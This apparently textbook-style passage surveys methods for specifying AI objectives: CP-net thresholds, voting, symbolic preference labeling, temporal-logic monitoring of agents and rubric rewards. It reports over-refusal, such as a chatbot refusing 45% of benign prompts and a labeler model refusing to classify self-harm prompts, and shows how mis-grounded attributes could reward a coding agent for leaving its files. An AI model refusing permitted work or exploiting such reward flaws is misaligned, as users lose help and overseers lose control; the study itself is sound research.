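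Suppose three people use the coding agent, and all of them agree with its owner about finishing and recording. Ruth wants it to stay within its files but never wants a question. Karim also wants it to stay, but wants a question every time. Jonas wants it to go outside its files and never wants a question. With F and R equal, the owner's rows rank all six pairs of outcomes, and each user's net ranks five. With $p=0.5$, the pairs contribute as follows:

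| Owner's preference | Ruth | Karim | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s\bar{a}$ over $sa$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $s\bar{a}$ over $\bar{s}a$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $s\bar{a}$ over $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $sa$ over $\bar{s}a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $sa$ over $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $\bar{s}a$ over $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance (total divided by 6) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

### Following the user within thresholds

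Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the decision procedure, which has four steps:

1. Set one threshold for the distance between the nets and another for the distance between decisions.
2. Compute the distance between the user's net and the ethical net.
3. If it is within the threshold, follow the user's preferences.
4. Otherwise, go down the user's ordering from the top until a decision is close enough to what the ethical priorities recommend.

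With a threshold of 0.3 between nets, the agent follows Ruth and Karim but has to look for a compromise with Jonas. The compromise depends on how the owner measures the distance between decisions. One simple measure is the number of attributes in which a decision differs from the owner's favourite, $s\bar{a}$. Jonas's favourite, $\bar{s}\bar{a}$, differs from it only in S, so it falls within a threshold of one attribute, even though the owner ranks it last of the four decisions.

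Counting places in the owner's ranking works better. Jonas's favourite is three places below the top, so a threshold of two places rules it out. The next outcomes in his ordering, $\bar{s}a$ and $s\bar{a}$, are both acceptable but incomparable in his net, so whether the agent leaves its files depends on which one the program happens to try first.

According to the abstract of *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making*, following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the user's own preferences. This result does not show how well the thresholds protect the priorities, and the example suggests three weaknesses in that protection.

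The distance counts reversed pairs and ignores how much each one matters, so Ruth and Karim are equally far from the owner even though Ruth's disagreement with the owner is more serious. Karim would put up with needless questions, while Ruth would have the agent go outside its files without asking.

The threshold also applies to a whole net at once. After Ruth's net passes, nothing checks individual decisions, so the agent follows her preference without asking if a task forces it outside its files.

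Agreement on other attributes lowers the measured distance even when people still disagree about scope. The figures above leave out F and R, on which everyone agrees. Including them gives 16 outcomes and reduces Jonas's distance from 0.75 to 0.43 and Ruth's from 0.25 to 0.17. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject Jonas's net over two attributes but accept it over four, although he still wants the agent outside its files.

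An owner could instead mark the rows that users may not reverse, such as the preferences for staying within the files and for asking before going outside them. A program can check directly whether a user's net reverses any of those rows. Karim's net would pass, and Ruth's and Jonas's would fail.

### What it costs to compute the distance

The exact distance is slow to compute because the number of pairs roughly quadruples with each yes-or-no attribute, and each pair may need a dominance query. With nine attributes there are 130,816 pairs, and Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two nets. They conjecture that no fast method exists. They also argue that even checking whether the distance is zero is hard, but this seems wrong for acyclic nets with full tables, because a program can quickly check whether two such nets are equivalent.

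Their faster methods work from the tables. One of them assumes that a single order of the attributes puts parents before children in both nets. It gives each attribute the same parents in both nets by repeating rows, and then looks for rows that differ. In a net with $m$ yes-or-no attributes, a differing row adds

$$2^{\,\ell+m-1-k}$$

reversed pairs, where $k$ is the number of parents and $\ell$ the number of attributes later in the order. Dividing the sum by the number of pairs of outcomes gives the approximate distance. For Ruth and Karim it is 1/6, or 0.17, instead of 0.25, and for Jonas it is 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 0.75. The errors arise because the method compares complete rankings and so fills in pairs that a net leaves open.

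Another approximation does not use the shared order. Both approximations took 27 milliseconds on nine attributes. When used to decide which of two random nets was closer to a third, the one that uses the shared order was wrong about 9% of the time, and the one that doesn't was wrong about 13%.

A neural network can be faster still. In *CPMetric* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), the network receives the graphs and tables of two CP-nets, turns each CP-net into a list of numbers and predicts the distance from the two lists. The researchers trained and tested it on random CP-nets with three to seven attributes. With seven, its average error was about 0.025 and each comparison took 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 0.037 and 4.65 milliseconds for the approximation that needs no shared order. When the network only had to place the distance in one of ten intervals, its advantage at seven attributes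 almost disappeared.

The network is probably least reliable for nets that nearly agree, which is where a threshold matters. Most pairs of random nets are a moderate distance apart, so its training data contained few close pairs. Training on a more balanced sample made the results much worse. Training also requires exact distances, which become impractical to compute for large nets.

More importantly, the network makes the check opaque again. If it estimates a user's net to be at a distance of 0.31 and the threshold is 0.30, neither the user nor the owner can see which preference caused the refusal. The table-based methods can list the differing rows and the number of reversed pairs that each contributes. Seven attributes give only 8,128 pairs, so a program could compute the exact distance for any disputed case. Owners who write lexicographic preference trees need no approximation, because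 *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Li and Kazimipour, 2018) gives an algorithm that counts the disagreements by walking through the two trees.

### When people accept breaking a rule

The threshold procedure treats the ethical net as fixed, but people often accept exceptions to rules they endorse. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied this with the rule against cutting in line, and the 2024 journal version tested a model of the answers. They recruited 407 people online and kept the data of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and read about people who wanted to skip it. For each of the 25 cases, participants answered yes or no to whether skipping the line was acceptable.

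Acceptance of cutting in line varied with the person's reason. At the deli, about 89% accepted it from a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, 85% from a customer who had dropped a spoon, 56% from one who wanted more tap water and 21% from one who wanted a sandwich. At the airport, 59% accepted it from a traveller whose flight left in 20 minutes, and 19% from one whose flight left in three hours.

A simple exception, such as letting people skip the line if they don't want the main thing it is for, doesn't explain this pattern. Most participants accepted the diabetic skipping the line to buy food, while only about 31% accepted it from a customer who just had questions about a catering order.

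Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the people in line and the person cutting would be in each case, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut the line. This last estimate had the strongest link with their verdicts, while the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. Awad and colleagues conclude that people follow rules quickly and automatically, but use slower reasoning about consequences and possible agreements to decide when to override them. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, since someone who has already decided that cutting is wrong may rate its consequences as worse. Asking for the ratings before or after the verdicts made no detectable difference.

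To represent such judgments, the researchers extended CP-nets to SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variable:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting. Nobody has to rank their values.
- Evaluation variables hold estimates, such as how much the last person in line would lose. A function computes each estimate from the situation.
- Preference variables have ordinary CP-net tables, whose conditions may refer to the other two kinds.

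An SEP-net never compares outcomes from different scenarios, because the person deciding doesn't choose the scenario. The owner of the coding agent could use "another team's service is down" as a scenario variable and "harm if every agent made this edit" as an evaluation variable, and make the preference about leaving the files depend on both.

The SEP-net that Awad and colleagues built from lookup tables predicted 78.7% of individual answers correctly, the same accuracy as XGBoost, a standard machine learning method. Based on the published shares, always giving the majority's answer to each case would be right about 72% of the time. The SEP-net is easier to read than XGBoost, but it needs the person's own ratings as input, which an agent would have to estimate. The researchers used the whole data set to decide which variables to connect, which may have raised the score slightly. They describe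 the 2022 study as being about what people think is right, not what is right.

### Voting over several CP-nets

Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundary. If several people share the decision, each can write a CP-net and they can vote on pairs of outcomes. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, analyse two voting rules. One outcome beats another under Pareto voting if everybody prefers it, and under majority voting if more than half of the voters do.

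Majority voting can go in circles. Suppose a security officer, a product manager and a developer have to write the coding agent's rules on scope and questions:

- The security officer has the owner's preferences. The agent should stay within its files, without asking, but ask if it leaves them.
- The product manager wants the agent to fix problems wherever they are, and agrees with the officer about when to ask.
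- The developer mainly wants no questions. Without one, the agent should go wherever the fix is needed. If it does ask, it should stay within its files, because questions about other teams' files take days to settle.

All three nets are acyclic, and each gives a complete ranking:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Security officer | $s\bar{a} \succ sa \succ \bar{s}a \succ \bar{s}\bar{a}$ |
| Product manager | $\bar{s}a \succ \bar{s}\bar{a} \succ s\bar{a} \succ sa$ |
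| Developer | $\bar{s}\bar{a} \succ s\bar{a} \succ sa \succ \bar{s}a$ |

The officer and the developer prefer $s\bar{a}$ to $\bar{s}a$. The officer and the manager prefer $\bar{s}a$ to $\bar{s}\bar{a}$. The manager and the developer prefer $\bar{s}\bar{a}$ to $s\bar{a}$. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle:

$$s\bar{a} \;\succ\; \bar{s}a \;\succ\; \bar{s}\bar{a} \;\succ\; s\bar{a}$$

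The remaining outcome, $sa$, loses to $s\bar{a}$ by three votes to none, so for every outcome there is another that a majority prefers. Pareto voting never produces a cycle, but here it ranks only $s\bar{a}$ above $sa$, the one pair on which all three voters agree. The other three outcomes are unbeaten, and each is some voter's favourite.

The table shows how hard the questions are for acyclic nets with yes-or-no attributes and a limited number of paths between attributes. "Second level" means the class above NP and coNP that also came up for answer set programs.

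| Question | Pareto voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given outcome beat another? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this outcome unbeaten? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there an unbeaten outcome? | always yes | complete for the second level |
| Does this outcome beat all others? | easy | complete for the second level |
| Does any outcome beat all others? | P | at least as hard as the second level |

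Checking whether an outcome is unbeaten is easy for one person's net but harder for a group, because an alternative that everybody prefers may be many flips away, and each person may reach it by a different chain of flips. It is easier to check whether an outcome beats all others under Pareto voting. This happens only if the outcome is everybody's favourite, so a program can find each person's favourite in one pass and check whether they match.

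The voters can also decide one attribute at a time. This is much quicker, but it works only if everyone's nets fit one order of the attributes. The nets in the example don't, because the officer and the manager decide about scope first and the developer decides about questions first. Lukasiewicz and Malizia warn that without a shared order, the vote may choose an outcome worse than another available one.

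Another option is to merge the nets into one that disagrees with the originals as little as possible. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best result for nets whose graphs are trees, and for some others. A merged net is convenient for a program to use, but in the example it would have to overrule a majority at least once.

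Reward models have this problem too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that the usual training methods assume a single preference model although users differ, so it isn't clear whether the resulting models satisfy users even on average. With written nets, the three people can at least see where they disagree.

### Preferences or agreed standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that combining preferences is the wrong goal. Much work on alignment defines human values as preferences because "values" alone is too vague to build on, but people can prefer things that an AI system should not help with. Somebody therefore has to judge which preferences are acceptable, and that judgment can't come from the preferences themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose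 assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise questions the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

Under this approach, the three colleagues would ask what anybody may expect of a coding agent that works in a shared code base, rather than adding up what each of them wants. The other teams whose files the agent might edit would also take part. They might agree that it must get permission from whoever maintains a file, even though none of them would have chosen that rule for their own convenience.

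But negotiations can also fail or favour whoever has more power. If the colleagues can't agree, they may have to vote after all, which would bring back the cycle.

Even so, the objection is mainly about where an objective comes from, and a symbolic language can record an agreed standard as well as a personal wish. The row "$s$ over $\bar{s}$" can mean that the agent ought to stay within its files, whether or not a particular user would like it to. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses CP-nets in this way, treating a situation as better, other things being equal, when the agent respects more of the prescriptions. Contrary-to-duty obligations apply once somebody has broken another duty, and they are awkward to express in many logics of obligation. The coding agent's rule that it should ask if it leaves its files is one example.

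These languages can also express other parts of a role's standards. Leaving out a row permits the agent to do either of two things, because the outcomes are then unranked. A hard constraint can express an absolute prohibition, and a level or an importance statement can give one duty priority over another. The role can be a scenario variable in an SEP-net, so that a tutor and a coding agent follow different tables and nobody has to rank one role's outcomes against the other's. Thresholds for how close an agent's preferences must be to the standard work less well, because an agent could meet one and still break an important duty.

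Unforeseen exceptions are harder to write down. Awad and colleagues discuss a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it safe and quiet. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and perhaps wheelchairs but allows drones. An author can add a row for each case, but only after thinking of it. Most people don't need such a list because they know the rule's purpose. An evaluation variable such as "disturbs or endangers visitors" would put that purpose into the specification and cover all three cases, but somebody or something would have to judge how much a particular drone disturbs the park. Standards full of words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" depend on such judgments throughout.

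## Applying explicit rules to attributes read by a language model

The languages described so far rank outcomes whose attribute values are already known. For a coding agent, a program can look up some of these values in an edit log, but determining whether the agent asked for permission or only announced what it was about to do requires interpreting what it wrote. In a hybrid specification, a neural network interprets the text and assigns attribute values, and explicit rules turn those values into a preference.

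*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes such a system, built to label training data for a chatbot. The method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A language model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) assigns the attribute values, eight handwritten rules derive a verdict on each response from these values, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts orders the pair. The system stores every value and verdict, so anyone can recompute a label without running the language model again.

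### Ten attributes, eight rules and five verdicts

One attribute is the topic of the prompt, which is benign, out of scope or one of eight sensitive subjects, such as self-harm, privacy, or chemistry and biology. A sensitive topic need not be dangerous, so a question about why some chemical reactions are hazardous counts as chemistry. The other nine attributes have the values yes and no:

- Three record a framing: whether the prompt mentions study or research, a specific past event or person, or a work of fiction.
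- Two record whether the prompt asks for a specific method or for ordered steps. If either is yes, the request is operational.
- Four describe the response: whether it is mainly a refusal, gives useful information, adds caveats, or points to sources of help.

The rules combine these values as follows. (Lyu and Rahmani removed R4, and no rule uses the attribute for caveats.)

| Rule | Prompt | Response | Verdict |
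|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | benign topic | refusal | unjustified refusal |
| R2 | sensitive, framed, not operational | refusal | unjustified refusal |
| R3 | sensitive, operational | refusal | justified refusal |
| R5 | sensitive, operational | useful information, no refusal | harmful compliance |
| R6 | benign topic | useful information, no refusal | helpful compliance |
| R7 | sensitive, framed, not operational | useful information, no refusal | helpful compliance |
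| R8 | any | neither a refusal nor useful information | partial compliance |
| R9 | self-harm, unless framed and not operational | refusal that points to help | justified refusal |

From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0). If the two verdicts tie, or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label. (Rule-Based Rewards, an earlier method, instead combines a grader's probabilities using fitted weights.)

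Swapping "helpful compliance" and "justified refusal" in this ranking would not change any label. Both responses share the prompt's attributes, so one can never receive the first verdict while the other receives the second.

### One pair from start to finish

In one prompt, the user supplies a passage and asks for examples, based on it, of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. Response A discusses the contrast, and response B declines to analyse advertising for legal services.

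The language model labeled the prompt as having a benign topic and a historical framing, and answered no for the other four prompt attributes. It marked response A as containing useful information, with no other attributes, and response B as a refusal with caveats. R6 therefore classifies A as helpful compliance, R1 classifies B as unjustified refusal, and A wins 4 to 1.

Someone who disagrees can specify whether they dispute the topic, the labeling of B as a refusal, the rule, or the ranking. Whether the prompt has a historical framing makes no difference, because no rule about benign topics uses it. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether such records help people find mistakes.

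### What a solver can check

Ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible assignments. Lyu and Rahmani encoded the rules in Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. In 25 of the 28 pairs of rules, the two rules have different verdicts, and Z3 proved that they can never both apply. Loose conditional rules can hide contradictions. Without the exception in R9, for example, refusing a student's question about self-harm while naming a helpline would be both justified and unjustified.

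No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 assignments. Of these, 384 have an out-of-scope topic. The other 92 are more worrying because they concern requests on sensitive topics that are neither framed nor operational. "What does ibuprofen do?" is probably one. Its topic is chemistry and biology, ordinary curiosity doesn't count as study, and it doesn't ask for a method. Neither a good answer nor a refusal would get a verdict, so the method could not teach a chatbot to prefer the answer.

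The number 476 doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. Lyu and Rahmani started from pairs containing 836 responses, and only seven of those responses had no applicable rule. But they had chosen the pairs partly because an earlier version of the labeler could rank them.

A solver also can't check whether a rule is sensible. "How should I dispose of leftover medicine?" has a sensitive topic and asks for a method, so under R5 an accurate answer would count as harmful compliance, and the chatbot would learn to refuse. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that R5 does not test whether the information is harmful or a safe alternative. Adding an attribute such as "the answer would help somebody cause harm" would fix the rule, but would leave the hardest judgment to the language model.

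### How well the language model reads the attributes

Six people annotated 200 prompts to check the model's readings, and Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's values with the most common human answer, leaving out ties. The last column below comes from a separate test on 465 finished labels and shows how many would reverse or disappear if all the model's yes answers for that attribute were changed to no.

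| Prompt attribute | Agreement with raters | Wrongly yes | Wrongly no | Labels affected by changing yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study or research framing | 78.5% | 36 | 1 | 61 of 292 |
| Historical framing | 96.9% | 6 | 0 | 2 of 38 |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 15 of 66 |
| Specific method | 93.7% | 9 | 2 | 47 of 219 |
| Ordered steps | 76.4% | 43 | 0 | 2 of 109 |

Only 30 of the 182 prompts scored for ordered steps asked for them, so a program that always answered no would have agreed with the raters 83.5% of the time, more than the language model did. The perfect score for fiction is based on 12 fictional prompts. Agreement on topic was 78.6%, but in 30 of the 40 mismatches the model chose a category that the raters' forms didn't offer.

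The model is least accurate at identifying requests for ordered steps, but these errors have little effect. A prompt that the model marks as asking for ordered steps usually also asks for a specific method, which is enough to make it operational. Errors about study or research matter more. The raters agreed least about this attribute, and the model marked it present more than twice as often as they did. When the model wrongly marks a plain question on a sensitive topic as study or research, R2 and R7 apply to a case the rules would otherwise not cover, so correcting these errors would remove labels.

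The model returned no attribute values for eight of the 200 prompts, all of them among the 22 marked as harmful requests about self-harm. Instead of classifying these prompts, it declined to provide self-harm content and encouraged the writer to seek help. That may be a good reply in a conversation, but it leaves the labeler without attribute values. The failure rate was 4% overall and 36% among the self-harm prompts, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. None of the prompts used for training failed in this way.

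How an owner asks for the values also affects them. In an earlier version, the model saw the prompt together with one response and assigned all ten attributes at once. In 291 of 481 pairs, it read the same prompt differently depending on the response. Lyu and Rahmani now have the model read each prompt alone and use the result for every response. This makes the readings consistent, but a mistake affects every response to that prompt.

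Even with identical rules, the labels also depend on which language model reads the attributes. When the prompt attributes came from GLM-4.5-Air instead, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared. With Mistral-Large, 396 stayed the same, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. Like Auto-Rubric's written criteria, the rules are only part of the objective, so the reading model's name and exact instructions also belong in the specification.

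### Training a chatbot on the labels

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it on the 465 pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They repeated the training with five random seeds. They tested the resulting models on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A program counted a response as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a typical refusal phrase.

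For comparison, Llama also judged the responses directly. It received a one-sentence description of each rule, without the attribute definitions, and gave each response a verdict in a single step. It ranked one response above the other in 443 of the 465 pairs and tied the remaining 22.

| Labels used for training | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
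| rules, 465 pairs | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| rules, 443 shared pairs | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| judge, 443 shared pairs | 45.6% | 84.8% |

On the shared pairs, the refusal rate on benign prompts was 5.1 points lower with the rules than with the judge (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5, reflecting only variation between seeds). The difference on toxic prompts was too small to distinguish from zero.

The eight rules account for little of the drop in refusals. When Lyu and Rahmani applied them to the attribute values from the earlier version, the chatbot refused 44.6% of the benign prompts, one point less than with the judge. The other four points of the drop came with the new readings of the prompts.

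It is also unclear why the labels had this effect. The judge preferred an answer to a refusal in 420 of the 443 pairs, while the rules did so in 359, so one might have expected the judge's labels to reduce refusals more. Perhaps examples of both justified and unjustified refusals help a model tell them apart, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Lyu and Rahmani describe the comparisons as exploratory and designed the one with the judge after seeing the main results. The rule-based labeler selected the pairs, so no chatbot was trained on pairs selected by the judge. They tested one chatbot, one set of rules and one reading model for the training labels. The refusal detector doesn't check whether an answer is helpful or whether a response to a toxic prompt is safe. About 70% of the responses to benign prompts reached the length limit of 200 tokens (words or word fragments). A later run with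 a higher limit left every refusal count unchanged, but they didn't assess the quality of the longer answers.

### Leaving the order of events to temporal logic

The same division of labour works for rules about sequences of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a family of monitoring programs. A language model or another labeler records which events occur at each step, and a program checks the record against formulas in linear temporal logic.

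The program works by progression, which means that after each step it rewrites the formula into what still has to hold. Take the coding agent's rule that it must not leave its files before asking:

- If the agent asks, nothing remains to be checked and the rule is satisfied.
- If it leaves before asking, the formula becomes false and the program reports a violation.
- If it does neither, the formula stays the same and the program waits for the next step.

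A language model acting as a judge has to keep track of all this itself. Alamdari and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the relevant events were further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew. In simulated delivery, cooking and science tasks, TRAC with a small language model as labeler detected violations as well as or better than much larger models acting as judges. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the same formulas on perfect event labels, so the test measures only how well each method applies the formulas, not whether the formulas are the right ones.

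TRAC provably never reports a violation while compliance is still possible, provided the labeler makes no mistakes. A single false report of `leaves` could mark the whole attempt as a violation, which is one reason a variant of TRAC resets the formula after each verdict and continues.

Other systems from 2026 use different logics. Lyu and Rahmani mention one that checks a model's inputs and outputs with answer set programming. They also describe POLARIS, which translates written safety policies into first-order logic, where a rule can refer to every object of a certain kind. POLARIS generates test questions for chatbots and traces each question to the rules it is based on.

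### When a network's symbols mean something else

Llama had learned what "refusal" and "fiction" mean before anyone wrote the eight rules. If an owner instead trains a network to read the attributes, and labels only the final verdicts to save work, the network can get every verdict right even though its attributes don't match their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

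The main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network reports a red light whenever a pedestrian is present, the car still stops, so no test of its decisions reveals the mistake. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would not stop for people in the road during one.

The coding agent can have the same problem. Suppose the owner labels attempts as acceptable if the agent stayed within its files or asked a person, and trains a network to read S and A from transcripts so that this rule gives the right verdicts. The network could swap the two attributes:

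| What happened | What the network reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| stayed, did not ask | left, asked | acceptable |
| stayed, asked | stayed, asked | acceptable |
| left, asked | stayed, did not ask | acceptable |
| left, did not ask | left, did not ask | unacceptable |

All four verdicts are correct. The owner then connects the network to the earlier utility function. If the agent finishes the task and keeps a record, leaving after a question should score 6, but it scores 12 because the network classifies it as the best outcome. Staying without a question should score 12 but scores 6. Training on these scores would teach the agent to leave its files.

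More examples of the same kind would not help, since the swapped network labels them all correctly. Marconato and colleagues measure the risk by counting the readings that fit all the labels. Here the network may read each of the three acceptable cases as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler case in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. A network is given three images of digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0. They point out that a guarantee about a formal specification covers the user's real requirement only if the specification captures that requirement and the symbols keep their intended meaning. A solver could prove that no two of the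 owner's rules conflict, and the proof would be just as valid for the swapped network.

### Fixing the meaning of the attributes

The most direct remedy is to label some attribute values as well as verdicts. If the network learns from labelled examples to recognise when the agent left after asking, the swap is no longer possible, but 8 of the 26 shortcuts remain. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of values. A version that needs less labelling gives the network a few typical examples of each attribute and has it classify new cases by their similarity to these.

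More informative labels also help. If the labels were the points from the owner's table for S and A (10, 8, 4 and 0) instead of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", each combination would have a different number and no shortcut would fit. Adding another pass-or-fail rule may help less. For example, a rule against needless questions, which applies when the agent both stays and asks, treats the two attributes alike, so swapping them would still satisfy it.

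An owner can also restrict the network's inputs. If one part reads S from the edit log alone and another reads A from the agent's messages alone, neither part can report the other's attribute. In this example, that removes all 26 shortcuts. The restriction works less well when the evidence for several attributes is in the same place. In a photograph of a street, for instance, another program first has to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light, and it may make mistakes.

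If none of this is enough, the owner can at least find out which attributes are unreliable. A method called bears trains several networks to give correct verdicts and encourages them to read the attributes differently. The networks disagree only on attributes whose meaning the labels don't determine, so people can label those attributes first. Five to ten networks were enough in the published tests.

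These methods have had mixed success. Marconato and colleagues list four that researchers have tried on real driving images, including labeling the attributes directly, and none removed every shortcut.

Reading models like Llama are less at risk of reasoning shortcuts, because their training text connects words such as "refusal" with their usual meanings. But Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that large pretrained models misidentify even some basic visual concepts, and it is an open question whether such models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Further training Llama on only the rules' verdicts could also create shortcuts, so it would be safer to keep checking its attribute values against human labels.

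### Teaching a robot safety concepts through its rules

NEUPRO, a robot system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains its perception in a way that can produce shortcuts. Its safety rules are in first-order logic. Under one rule, a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors close to a person. An existing vision model finds the objects in a photograph, and a small network gives each statement about them a value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the values of statements joined by "and". If "holding scissors" gets 0.9 and "close to a person" gets 0.8, "unsafe" gets 0.72.

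People mainly label whether each scene satisfies the rule, and training passes the error back through the multiplication to the network. If someone marks the scene as safe, training lowers both multiplied values, even though only one may have been wrong.

NEUPRO gave the correct safety verdict in 92% to 100% of the test scenes, depending on the task, and in 92% when it handled all seven tasks together. Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, scored 55% on the combined set, even with the rules in its prompt. Separate conventional classifiers for each task scored 79% to 98%.

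These figures measure verdicts, so they cannot rule out shortcuts. Ye and colleagues' direct check of eight concepts is more relevant. NEUPRO read the concepts more accurately than the vision-language models did, though the check used only five test images per concept. The concepts also stayed accurate with unfamiliar objects and in other tasks, where a shortcut like the one in the ambulance would probably show up.

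People must still write every rule, and the system has no information about objects that the vision model fails to detect. It also evaluates single photographs, so it cannot determine whether the scissors are moving towards the person or away.

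## Using weighted criteria as the training reward

Lyu and Rahmani's rules sort responses into five verdicts and rank the verdicts. Developers who train language models on written criteria usually do something simpler. A grader, itself a language model, scores the response on each criterion, and a program adds up the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

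$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the grader's score, often 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The whole list of criteria is a rubric. Many systems also divide the total by the sum of the weights, so that the reward lies between 0 and 1.

### Why "ask only when out of scope" needs a joint term

This formula is the plain additive model, which can't represent the owner's view that the coding agent should ask a person only before going outside its files. If "stays within its files" and "asks a person first" are separate criteria, a positive weight on asking rewards needless questions, and a negative weight penalises necessary ones.

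The owner can write the condition into a single criterion, such as "asks a person before leaving its files, and otherwise doesn't ask". But then both mistakes lose the same number of points, whereas the owner's penalties were 4 points for leaving without asking and 2 for a needless question. Two criteria with negative weights, one for each mistake, would keep the difference.

Alternatively, the owner can keep the two simple criteria and add a joint term that multiplies their scores:

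$$10\,s_S+4\,s_A-6\,s_S s_A$$

A question adds 4 points if the agent leaves its files ($s_S = 0$) and 4 − 6 = −2 points if it stays within them. The four possible totals are 10, 8, 4 and 0, which match the owner's table for S and A. The grader only has to make two simple judgments, and the program applies the condition.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes how, when scoring ignores such dependencies, a response can earn credit for one criterion despite failing its prerequisite. For example, a coding agent could earn points for explaining its question clearly when it had no reason to ask. The paper proposes a graph in which some criteria are prerequisites for others or activate them, much as the arrows in a CP-net make one preference depend on another attribute. In its tests, this worked better than a flat sum and better than a strict rule that cancels all credit when a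 prerequisite fails.

Written weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a grader's scores for good and bad responses may be larger on some criteria than on others. If a good and a bad response score 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion has four times as much influence at equal weight. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the imbalance but produces many ties.

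### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach, which OpenAI developed because its human safety labels were repeatedly flawed. Some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. After the first training run on human labels, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set because the data contained too few examples in which a refusal ranked low.

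The researchers broke the desired behaviour down into propositions such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user's request". A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then sort combinations of propositions into classes such as ideal, less good and unacceptable, depending on the kind of request. For example, a polite refusal is ideal if the model should decline the request and unacceptable if it should help.

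The probability of each class also goes into the reward. A program computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, so these features are joint terms. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}=R_{\text{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where the $\phi_i$ are the 18 to 23 features for that kind of request and $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness. An owner could read the second part of this objective but not the first.

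To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, in a known order of quality. A prompt that called for a refusal might get one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. If response $a$ should score higher than response $b$, the pair adds $\max(0,\,1+R_{\text{tot}}(b)-R_{\text{tot}}(a))$ to the training loss. This loss is 0.6 when $a$ leads $b$ by 0.4 points, and falls to zero once the lead reaches one point. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

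Members of the team then judged the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training signal for safety | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| none (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| human labels | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

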